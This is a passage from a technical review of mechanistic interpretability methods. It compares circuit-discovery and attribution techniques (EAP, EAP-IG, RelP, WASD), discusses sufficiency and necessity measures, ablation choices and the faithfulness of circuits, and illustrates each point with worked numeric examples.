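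| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

All three methods do far better than chance, and they have little room to improve on the two easiest tasks. Their ranking depends on the model. EAP did slightly better than EAP-IG here, but on IOI in Qwen-2.5 its distance was 0.15 and EAP-IG's was only 0.02. Mueller and colleagues found EAP-IG the best on average across both measures. Methods with similar results can also find different circuits. Li and Subramani found little overlap between the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP.

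Exact patching of every edge was not always best, even though it has no approximation error. Its distance on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they could only run it on fewer examples, and because testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

The benchmark also includes a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit, so the edges themselves can be checked. A score of 1 means that every edge in the true circuit ranks above every other edge, and random scoring got 0.44. EAP got 0.73, EAP-IG 0.71 and exact patching only 0.28. The version of IG that moves internal activations did best, with 0.81. These results come from a single artificial model, but they suggest that a method that reproduces behaviour well may not find the right edges.

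Later entrants have made modest gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several methods, and another discarded edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training examples. The second team's approach had the lowest distance on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

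### The impossibility results

Some attribution scores are also mathematically limited in what they can reveal. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines scores for input features, such as an applicant's income in a model that predicts loan defaults. It studies whether a user can tell from a feature's score how the output would respond to changes in that feature near its actual value.

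Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. IG has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
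2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour under consideration inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, no test based only on the score can be guaranteed to distinguish two local behaviours better than random guessing. For any such test, sensitivity and specificity, each taken for its least favourable model, sum to at most 1.

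A score that satisfies completeness need not indicate how a model behaves near the actual input, even when the model has only one feature x. Let x = 1, with baseline 0, and compare the functions x, min(1, 2x) and min(2x, 2 − x). All three are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. Yet near x = 1 the first is increasing, the second is flat and the third is decreasing. The general proof similarly changes the function far from the actual value until the score comes out as desired.

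Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets. In almost all their tests, IG and SHAP were close to random guessing at determining whether the output was sensitive to a feature, or whether increasing the feature would raise the output. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The gradient is provably reliable for small enough changes.

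The theorem can apply to internal units if one treats the activations in a layer as inputs to the rest of the network. The first assumption is then plausible, because activations are continuous and a corrupted prompt often changes them a lot. The second assumption is plausible for early layers but not for the last one, after which the logit difference is close to a linear function. The theorem does not cover attribution patching and EAP-IG because they are not complete in general, but this does not make them reliable.

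The theorem matters most for someone who takes a positive score to mean that amplifying a unit slightly will raise the output. Circuit researchers usually ask instead what happens when a unit's activation is set to its baseline value. Completeness answers this exactly for a single unit, but for several units it gives only the effect of changing them all together. Comparing min(1, a + b) with ab shows how much the effect of changing each unit alone can still vary.

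It is also a worst-case result, so it does not show that scores are useless for any particular trained model. RelP's scores correlate with activation patching at 0.956, which is far better than guessing, at least for the effects of single units on one task.

### Attribution as a first filter

One reply to these objections is that attribution scores only need to be good enough to choose what to test. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that attribution patching was meant to find candidates for further testing by intervention. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. This answers the user's question directly, but checking whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features might take about 20,000 runs.

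To save compute, Zhang and Wang propose scoring every unit, flagging the scores for which the second-order term is relatively large, and correcting only those. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this achieved 97% of the benefit of correcting every score with 28% of the compute. In a test on Pythia-410M, the flags covered 89% of the scores that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged scores were that far off.

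This reply works well for units on the shortlist, because an intervention can expose a score that is too high. It does not help with units that the filter wrongly leaves out. A shortlist of 20 would have missed the head that ranked 27th. With min(1, a + b), a gradient filter would discard both units, and ablating them one at a time would seem to confirm that decision. IG or RelP would keep both, but only a joint ablation would show that the output depends on them. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, so researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations and need a score to choose which ones.

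## Sufficient features and necessary features

Intervening on several features at once can show whether they are sufficient or necessary for an output, which attribution scores leave open. A set of features is sufficient if holding it fixed keeps the output the same when the other features change, and necessary if removing it stops the model from producing that output. Researchers first studied sufficiency for input features, such as the words of a review or the entries on a loan application, where the definitions are easiest to follow.

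### Three versions of sufficiency

Suppose a classifier takes three input features, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. On the input a = b = c = 1, it outputs 1. To explain this, one picks a subset S of the features, keeps them at their actual values x_S, and gives the other features new values z. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, call S a sufficient reason if the predicted class f stays the same. They distinguish three versions, depending on which values the other features may take:

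| Version | Values of the other features | Condition for sufficiency | Is {a} sufficient here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One fixed set of values z | f(x_S; z) = f(x) | Only if the baseline has b = 1 or c = 1 |
| Robust | Any values in a stated range | f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z in the range | No, because b and c could both be 0 |
| Probabilistic | Random draws from a distribution | Pr[f(x_S; z) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ | With fair coin flips, only if δ is at least 1/4 |

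The pair {a, b} is sufficient in all three versions. The baseline version is the easiest to check because it takes only one run, but its result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline were all 1s, even the empty set would be sufficient.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use the baseline version to find sufficient input subsets, their term for small sets of features that keep the model's score above a threshold. They mask a feature by replacing it with its average over the dataset. The search masks features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss lowers the score least, until all are masked. It then restores features in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold, and the restored features form one sufficient subset. The procedure sets this subset aside and repeats the search on the remaining features, stopping when they can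 no longer reach the threshold. Each subset is therefore sufficient alone, and the whole collection is necessary because masking all of it changes the decision.

The robust version comes from logic. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) starts from prime implicants, which are sets of conditions that guarantee a formula is true and from which no condition can be dropped. For a classifier, the equivalent is an "abductive" explanation, a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), other researchers independently proposed the same idea for yes/no classifiers based on Bayesian networks. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), Marques-Silva argues that explanations without such a guarantee can be useless in practice. He mentions an explanation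 of a declined loan application that was equally consistent with an approved one.

Abductive explanations answer the question "why?", and contrastive explanations answer "why not?" by naming a minimal set of features whose change could alter the prediction. Each kind determines the other, and *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) relies on this duality to study only the abductive kind. In the three-feature classifier, changing any two features can flip the output, so a sufficient set must include at least one feature from every pair, which requires at least two features.

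A guarantee over every possible input is hard to achieve for text, because some replacement for the remaining words will nearly always change what should come next. The baseline and probabilistic versions are more practical, but masked inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to them may reveal little about how it treats ordinary inputs. Bassan and colleagues address this by training a model to output a short sufficient subset along with each prediction, so that it encounters masked inputs during training. This produces a new model that is easier to explain, but does not help to explain an existing one.

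### Two meanings of necessity

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define both notions as probabilities. For a condition q on the input, such as a = 1, and an outcome y:

probability of sufficiency = P(f = y | q holds)

probability of necessity = P(q holds | f = y)

They compare sufficiency and necessity to the precision and recall of a classifier that predicts y whenever q holds. If fair coin flips determine the three features, four of the eight possible inputs give an output of 1, and a = 1 in three of those four. The condition a = 1 therefore scores 3/4 on both measures. The condition a = b = 1 has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 1/2, because it misses the two cases where c and exactly one of a and b equal 1.

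Necessity in this sense is coverage, the share of cases with the outcome that also meet the condition. Pearl defines necessity as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the condition, given that both were present. His definition measures dependence, which is also what ablation experiments test for. When all three features are 1, switching a to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a is not necessary in Pearl's sense, despite its coverage of 3/4.

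A set of features can be sufficient while each of its members is necessary. One sentiment classifier wrongly rated the text "read book forget movie" as positive. Watson and colleagues found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for this rating, and that replacing any one of them with the filler word "plate" made the rating negative.

For language models, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the two notions into measures that many later papers have used. *ERASER* is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the "rationale" for each answer, meaning the snippets of text that support it. To test whether a model relied on a rationale r that some method has extracted from a text x, they compare the probability m of the predicted class with and without it:

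sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both drops in probability, so, confusingly, a good rationale has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. If the probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.85 for the rationale alone and 0.30 for the text without the rationale, then sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.60.

The results again show that plausible explanations need not be faithful. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared words with high attention weights to words chosen by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the predictions around an input. The attention weights agreed better with the passages people had marked, scoring 0.417 to LIME's 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But removing LIME's words lowered the probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for the high-attention words.

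### Why Shapley values and sufficient subsets disagree

Watson and colleagues prove that Shapley values are built from probabilities of sufficiency. A feature's Shapley value is the average increase in sufficiency when that feature is added to a subset of the other features. An explanation made of these averages can differ greatly from a list of features that suffice.

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, show this with a sentiment model that consists of four rules. It returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good". Otherwise it returns 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains only "good", and 0 if it contains none of these. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7, and its only minimal sufficient subset is {"nice"}. The Shapley values are as follows:

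| Word | Effect if added first | Effect if added after the other word | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nice" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

Both explanations are correct. "Nice" determined the score, but without it the model would have used "good" instead. The Shapley values do not show that "good" was only a fallback, just as they do not distinguish min(1, a + b) from ab.

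Sufficient subsets have the opposite weakness, in that they leave out evidence that cancels out. Another of Camburu and colleagues' models adds up scores for different aspects of a beer. One review praises the beer's "amazing appearance" (1) and "good smell" (0.6) but criticises its "bad taste" (−0.6), for a total of 1. The minimal sufficient subset is {"amazing", "appearance"}, which doesn't show the user that the model also scored smell and taste. Shapley values include both, giving 0.40 to "good" and −0.23 to "bad". But they also give 0.12 to "appearance" and only 0.03 to "taste", although the model treats all aspects alike.

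Removing words can also create effects that were absent from the original input. For example, one model scores only smell and links each judgement to the nearest aspect. It gives "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" a score of −0.3 because of the word "peculiar". But when "Tastes" is missing, the model links "horrible" to the smell. "Tastes" therefore gets a misleading Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the value for "peculiar". The sufficient subset {"peculiar", "smell"} is a better explanation.

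In other cases, sufficient subsets mislead. For "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", a model that scores only taste has two minimal sufficient subsets, because "Tastes" can be paired with either "amazing". But the model links the second "amazing" to taste only when other words are missing. The Shapley values, 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second, show that the first matters more.

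Camburu and colleagues suggest using sufficient subsets and Shapley values together. A sufficient subset is better for showing what was enough for a particular prediction, and Shapley values are better for showing what else the model responds to when parts of the input are missing.

### Running a circuit alone and removing it

The same tests work for units inside a model, with the complication that a unit's activation depends on earlier units, whereas an input feature stays at whatever value one gives it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize".

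The neuron is sufficient in the sense that the model still outputs "Prize" when a researcher runs it on two random words but sets the neuron to its value from the original prompt. But if the researcher ablates everything else and lets the neuron compute its own activation, the neuron loses the inputs that determine its activation, and the model fails. A circuit that has to run alone must also include the head and the paths from both words.

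Circuit evaluations usually let the units compute their own activations. Let m(M) be the behaviour of the whole model, such as its average logit difference, and m(∅) the behaviour when every unit under study is ablated. For a circuit C, Arora and colleagues use two scores:

recovery score = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(C) is the behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and m(M without C) is the behaviour when only the circuit is ablated. A perfect circuit has a recovery score of 1 and a completeness of 0. The recovery score tests sufficiency under one kind of ablation. Arora and colleagues call it "faithfulness", as many papers do.

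Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the whole model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If it is 3.3 for the circuit alone and 1.9 for the model without the circuit, then:

recovery score = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8

completeness = (1.9 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.4

The circuit preserves 80% of the behaviour, but the rest of the model can produce 40% of it without the circuit. If every unit made a separate contribution to the total, the two scores would add up to 100%. They add up to 120%, so some of the contributions must be redundant.

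Some circuits do well on both scores. Arora and colleagues found about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose scores on subject–verb agreement were close to 1 and 0. Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small a little differently, dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's without subtracting m(∅).

They also proposed a stricter test of completeness, in which the circuit and the model must still behave alike after the same units are removed from both. For every subset T of the circuit, the difference

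|m(C without T) − m(M without T)|

should be small. The simpler completeness score covers only the case where T is the whole circuit. Wang and colleagues could not try all subsets, since 26 heads have about 67 million of them. The difference was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case by adding heads to T one at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, compared with the model's original logit difference of 3.56. Under some ablations, then, the circuit behaves nothing like the model.

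### AND, OR and additive combinations

Whether a unit looks necessary or sufficient depends on how it combines with others. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways units combine, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates. They built a toy transformer in which two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, feed into a third unit. Each head outputs 0 when ablated and 1 when active, except that an active A₂ outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate.

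| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | max(0, A₁ + A₂ − 1) | min(1, A₁ + A₂) | A₁ + A₂ |
| Output with both heads active | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Fall in output when only A₁ is corrupted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rise in output when only A₁ is restored | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recovery score of A₁ alone | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Completeness of A₁ alone | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The OR gate is the min(1, a + b) example from the discussion of attribution scores. Corrupting one head alone has no effect, but restoring one head in a corrupted run recovers the whole output. In the AND gate, corrupting either head destroys the output, and restoring only one has no effect.

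Corrupting units in a clean run finds those that are necessary for the behaviour, including all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates. Restoring units in a corrupted run finds those that are sufficient to bring the behaviour back, including all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates. Heimersheim and Nanda call these procedures noising and denoising, and stress that neither result implies the other. Most methods for finding circuits only corrupt clean runs, so they tend to miss OR gates.

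Methods differ in how much they miss. A greedy search tests connections in turn and permanently removes any that seem unimportant. At an OR gate, it removes whichever connection it tests first and keeps the other, which is then indispensable. Edge attribution patching scores each connection with all the others intact, and in the toy model it found neither of the OR gate's connections.

A circuit can omit gate inputs and still have a high recovery score. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best possible recovery score contains every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best possible completeness score contains every input of the OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate, since removing one input is enough to disable an AND gate. So optimising for small size and one score can produce a circuit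 that does badly on the other.

To remedy this, they search in both directions. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the circuit found by corrupting, OR if it appears only in the one found by restoring, and ADDER if it appears in both. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same scheme. In GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by corrupting alone. The combined circuits reproduced the behaviour about as well, or better with edge attribution patching.

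The labels also helped explain the IOI circuit. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For instance, the induction heads needed input from both the duplicate-token heads and the previous-token heads. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, which suggests that these heads can substitute for each other.

However, the labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the circuit found by corrupting is much larger, it will contain ADDER connections that the other circuit lacks, and the procedure will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of connections, but some labels may still be wrong.

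Both tests miss some combinations of inputs. If a unit is active whenever at least two of its three inputs are, corrupting one input while all three are active leaves the unit active, and restoring one while all three are corrupted leaves it inactive. Testing the inputs one at a time would therefore find none of them, whether by corrupting or restoring. One can build this unit out of AND and OR gates, so it is consistent with Chen and colleagues' claim that any circuit is a combination of their gates. But their guarantees about what each procedure finds apply to single gates connected directly to the output.

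### Backup heads and other redundancy

The best-known case of redundancy is in the IOI circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the logits, and used the term "backup name movers" for the eight with the largest influence. Before the ablation, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured the subject. Wang and colleagues suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so discourages reliance on any one part.

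Backup is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of this "Hydra effect" in which other units made up for about 70% of a lost unit's contribution. An ablation can often detect the remaining 30%, but this is much smaller than the unit's original contribution.

Backup heads differ from the two inputs of an ordinary OR gate because they contribute little until something else fails. An explanation of a normal run could reasonably leave them out, even though their presence makes the name movers hardly necessary in Pearl's sense. An explanation of what the model would do after damage has to include them. Wang and colleagues' completeness test concerns behavior after damage, so a circuit that fails it may still describe the normal run accurately.

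*Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) reports an even wider gap between sufficiency and necessity. It adapts the *ERASER* measures to attention heads, with higher scores now better on both. On 50 IOI prompts, the six GPT-2 small heads with the largest patching effects scored 100% on sufficiency but only 22% on comprehensiveness. Mahale concludes that the heads are sufficient but not necessary, because the model has backup mechanisms.

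The 22% was measured directly, as the average drop in the logit difference when the six heads were ablated. Mahale calculated the 100% by patching the heads one at a time, adding up their effects, and dividing the total by the clean logit difference, rather than by running the six heads alone. The effects add up to about 4.2, which is 61.4% of the gap between the corrupted logit difference of −3.53 and the clean one of 3.36. Since 4.2 is more than 3.36, the score may be exactly 100% on every prompt only because it was capped.

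The six heads would probably do badly if run alone. They include S-inhibition heads but none of the duplicate-token or induction heads, which supply the position signal that the S-inhibition heads pass on. When Wang and colleagues altered this signal in those earlier heads, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they altered it in the S-inhibition heads.

A comparison with random heads also weakens the result. Six random heads scored 46.7% on sufficiency and 28.8% on comprehensiveness, so removing them did slightly more damage than removing the chosen six. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 36.0% for the chosen heads and 35.6% for the random ones. Mahale's low comprehensiveness score fits what Wang and colleagues found about backup heads, but the study does not show that six heads are enough.

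## Whether a sufficient circuit is the one the model uses

A circuit that passes the recovery test is sufficient for a behaviour under one kind of ablation. Researchers usually want to conclude something stronger, that the intact model produces the behaviour by means of this circuit. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. When the circuit runs alone, it reproduces the model's behaviour.
2. Ablating the rest of the model does not change how the circuit works.
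3. The search for the circuit could not have assembled one that the model does not use.
4. Therefore the model produces the behaviour by means of this circuit.

The recovery score is evidence only that the circuit reproduces the behaviour. If ablation changes how the circuit works, the score measures an altered network. If a search can assemble a working circuit from unrelated parts, a high score may reflect only how good the search was.

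### Averages and single prompts

A circuit often reproduces the model's behaviour only on average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small one prompt at a time. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the division by the model's logit difference comes before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Dividing on each prompt first gives 50% and 300%, which average 175%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation to get their 87%, and the second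 gives a substantially higher figure. Some of the extreme scores on single prompts are less alarming than they look, because any ratio becomes huge when the model's own logit difference is close to 0.

A circuit can also produce a behaviour more strongly than the full model does, if it leaves out units that suppress that behaviour. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes such a circuit, with a recovery score of 3.48, and a circuit for in-context learning can outperform the intact model.

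### Six choices in an ablation experiment

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Heads and MLP blocks, neurons, learned features |
| What to replace | A unit's whole output, its input to one other unit, or a whole path from input to output |
| What to replace it with | Zero, an average, the value from another prompt, or a value from a run with added noise |
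| Where in the text | At every token, or only where the circuit does not use the unit |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one |
| Which set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then varied some of the choices for known circuits.

Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads, using averages and taking account of token positions. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every connection outside the IOI circuit, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating connections is the closer test of Wang and colleagues' diagram, because ablating only the heads outside the circuit leaves all connections between its 26 heads intact, including those missing from the diagram. Some of the agreement between circuit and model therefore seems to depend on connections that the explanation omits.

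Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every token also lowered the score. The score rose with the number of sentences in the average. It was also higher for sentences that began "When John and Mary" than for those that began "When Mary and John", with John as the giver in both cases.

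The docstring circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak found in a small attention-only model, predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. In their own test, the circuit ranked the right name first on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. They ran this test by replacing the outputs of whole heads at all tokens. Restricting the circuit to the token positions in its description made its accuracy much lower, which suggests that important computation happens at other positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, accuracy was far higher if they replaced values with averages than if they used values from another prompt. If Heimersheim and Janiak had tested connections, they might have trusted their circuit much more or much less, depending on which replacement they used.

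Some of these choices have a right answer. A circuit made of connections needs a test that ablates connections, and one that specifies token positions needs a test that distinguishes between those positions. But there is often no right replacement for an activation, because different replacements correspond to different questions.

Miller and colleagues show that whether a connection seems necessary can depend on how it is ablated. They use a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a compiler produced its weights. At each position, it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only information about position, which is the same for every input of a given length. The connection seems unnecessary when its value is replaced with one from another input of the same length, because nothing changes, but essential when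 its value is set to zero (zero ablation), because that destroys the position information. Three search algorithms had previously failed to recover the complete "true" circuit, which was defined using zero ablation, while the algorithms substituted values from other inputs. All three recovered it perfectly once the target and the search used the same kind of ablation.

The same applies to IOI, where zero ablation can reveal what makes GPT-2 small output a name at all, but replacing activations with their average over similar sentences cannot. Two different scores for one circuit may both be correct, because the 87% score depends on the ablation as well as the circuit. "The circuit for this task" is therefore not well defined until someone specifies the ablation.

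### Activations that no input produces

Ablation can also change how the remaining units work by giving them inputs unlike any they normally receive. Replacing a unit's output with zero is arbitrary, as Li and Subramani note, and using its average can be just as unusual. If a head outputs +1 for half of all prompts and −1 for the other half, its average is 0, a value it never produces. Later units were trained on +1 and −1, so their response to 0 may be arbitrary.

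Activations taken from another prompt are individually realistic, but mixing them with activations from the current prompt creates an unrealistic combination. In a test of the IOI circuit, the name movers may process a sentence about Mary and John while the heads around them carry activations from a sentence about three other people, a state that no single sentence produces.

Ablating a model with values from other prompts can add information. Miller and colleagues examined a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Ablating the whole model with averages left accuracy at about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Ablating it with values from prompts about other athletes lowered accuracy to 0%, because the other athlete always played a different sport and the model named that sport instead.

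These problems need not make circuits look better than they are. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. If so, a circuit that works despite them deserves more trust. This argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but weaker for one that an algorithm found by searching a vast number of possible circuits, because the search will favour the rare cases where unusual activations happen to help.

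### What a search can assemble

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which should make circuits easier to read. They tested the models on 20 tasks that each had two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

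To find a circuit, the researchers attached an on–off switch to each unit, where a unit could be a neuron, an attention channel, or a single entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They then adjusted the switches by gradient descent to make the circuit small while keeping its task error low. Units that were off stayed at their average activation over the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar training loss. The circuit for closing strings has just 12 units and 9 connections. When the researchers ablated the circuits and left the rest of the model running, task performance collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

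However, the algorithm scores circuits on whether their answers are correct, not on whether they match the model's. A later replication, which used models trained on simple English stories, confirmed that circuits in weight-sparse models are usually smaller and look interpretable. But it also showed that the algorithm can find a circuit for a task the model doesn't perform. One of the original tasks was to complete sentences like "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she". The replication changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which is not how the model completes these sentences. The algorithm still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, though it used about 30 units, compared with about 10 for the real task.

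The nonsense circuit was three times the size of the real one, which is somewhat reassuring. But 30 units is still few, and even with only 1,000 units to choose from, there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to pick 30. Earlier work on images found that similar methods can extract good classifiers from networks with random weights, which contain no learned mechanism.

Strictly speaking, the nonsense circuit is no counterexample to the argument, because it does not reproduce the model's behaviour. It shows how much freedom the search has. An algorithm that can make a model give the wrong words may also make it give the right words in a way the model does not use. The replication found several signs of this in circuits for real tasks:

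- In the full model, one attention head attended strongly from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word. It still worked because the circuit had kept only value units that were active on names and almost silent elsewhere.
- One unit was active in the positive direction on male names in the full model, but in the negative direction on female names in the circuit.
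- Another unit distinguished questions from statements in the circuit. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

The last two cases contradict the assumption that ablation doesn't change how the circuit works. A researcher who looked only at the pruned circuit would describe each unit clearly, but the descriptions would be false of the intact model.

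The clearest failure came from a simplified version of IOI. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. The training sentences always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it could not have been relying only on the second name.

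The replication ran the algorithm 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached the required accuracy. Many of the circuits were small and accurate on the training sentences but gave the right pronoun a probability near 0 on same-gender sentences, so the rule they followed could not explain the model's success on those sentences. Some of the other circuits generalised well, so which explanation the algorithm found depended partly on chance.

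The replication mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed around 100 more units. The results also don't count against weight-sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

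### How layer normalisation helps a small circuit

Layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, partly explains these small circuits. Suppose that 100 units each add 0.1 to the stream in the direction of the right answer, and that the stream's size is 20. After normalisation, the signal is 10 / 20 = 0.5. If a circuit keeps only 10 of these units, and removing everything else shrinks the stream's size to 2, the signal is 1 / 2 = 0.5, as strong as before. The 10 units appear to produce the whole signal because normalisation makes their contributions ten times larger than in the full model.

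The replication found that pruning did shrink the final residual stream. Recording the divisors in the full model and reusing them when the circuit runs alone prevents the amplification. In the example, the signal would then be only 1 / 20 = 0.05. With this change, the algorithm needed much larger circuits to reach the same accuracy.

Fixing the divisors did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. The circuits generalised better to same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. The search may also compensate for missing units in other ways. For instance, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift each circuit's final logits to improve its accuracy, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

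### Units that can force an output

*WASD* raises the same problem in a different form. In this method, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for a few units that preserve a model's output when they are held at chosen values and the prompt changes. If r is a set of units with chosen values, x the original prompt and x′ a randomly edited version, they define

precision of r = P[f(x′ | do(r)) = f(x)],

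where f is the token the model predicts. They call r sufficient if its precision is at least 0.9. This resembles the probabilistic version of sufficiency, except that the units need not have their actual values.

The method works as follows:

1. Edit the prompt in several ways, and record each unit's activation and its contribution to the output in an attribution graph.
2. Give each unit a target value of 6.5 times its highest recorded activation.
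3. Go through the units from the largest average contribution to the smallest, setting each to its target and keeping it if precision rises.
4. Stop when precision reaches 0.9, then drop any unit that turns out to be unneeded.

On a sentiment task with Gemma-2-2B, fixing the units selected by WASD, an average of only 1.53, preserved 91.92% of outputs. Fixing the top three units of an attribution graph preserved 46.37%, and fixing the top ten preserved only 30.95%. On a task of completing factual statements, WASD preserved 92.60% with 2.82 units, compared with about half for the attribution graphs.

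Yu and colleagues also amplified the units from the attribution graphs, tuning the factor for the best precision, so amplification alone does not explain this gap. But WASD selects units by testing what happens when they are fixed, and it keeps searching until at least 90% of outputs stay the same, so a result near 92% is largely expected. The comparison does show that a high attribution score poorly predicts which units can control the output.

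The factor of 6.5 makes it hard to conclude that the chosen units produced the original output. Suppose a model outputs "positive" whenever the activations of four units, a, b, c and d, sum to at least 2. On the original review, a = b = c = 1 and d = 0.4. On an edited review, all four are 0 unless someone sets them to another value. Setting any two of a, b and c to their original values is enough to produce "positive", but setting only one of them is not. If the original values are multiplied by 6.5, a is enough by itself. So is d, at 6.5 × 0.4 = 2.6, even though it made no difference to the original output.

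Yu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that too large a factor would reduce the method to finding which output a single neuron prefers. They chose 6.5 after trying different values to balance precision and size, but this does not rule out that outcome. An average of 1.53 units suggests that a single amplified unit was enough for many sentences.

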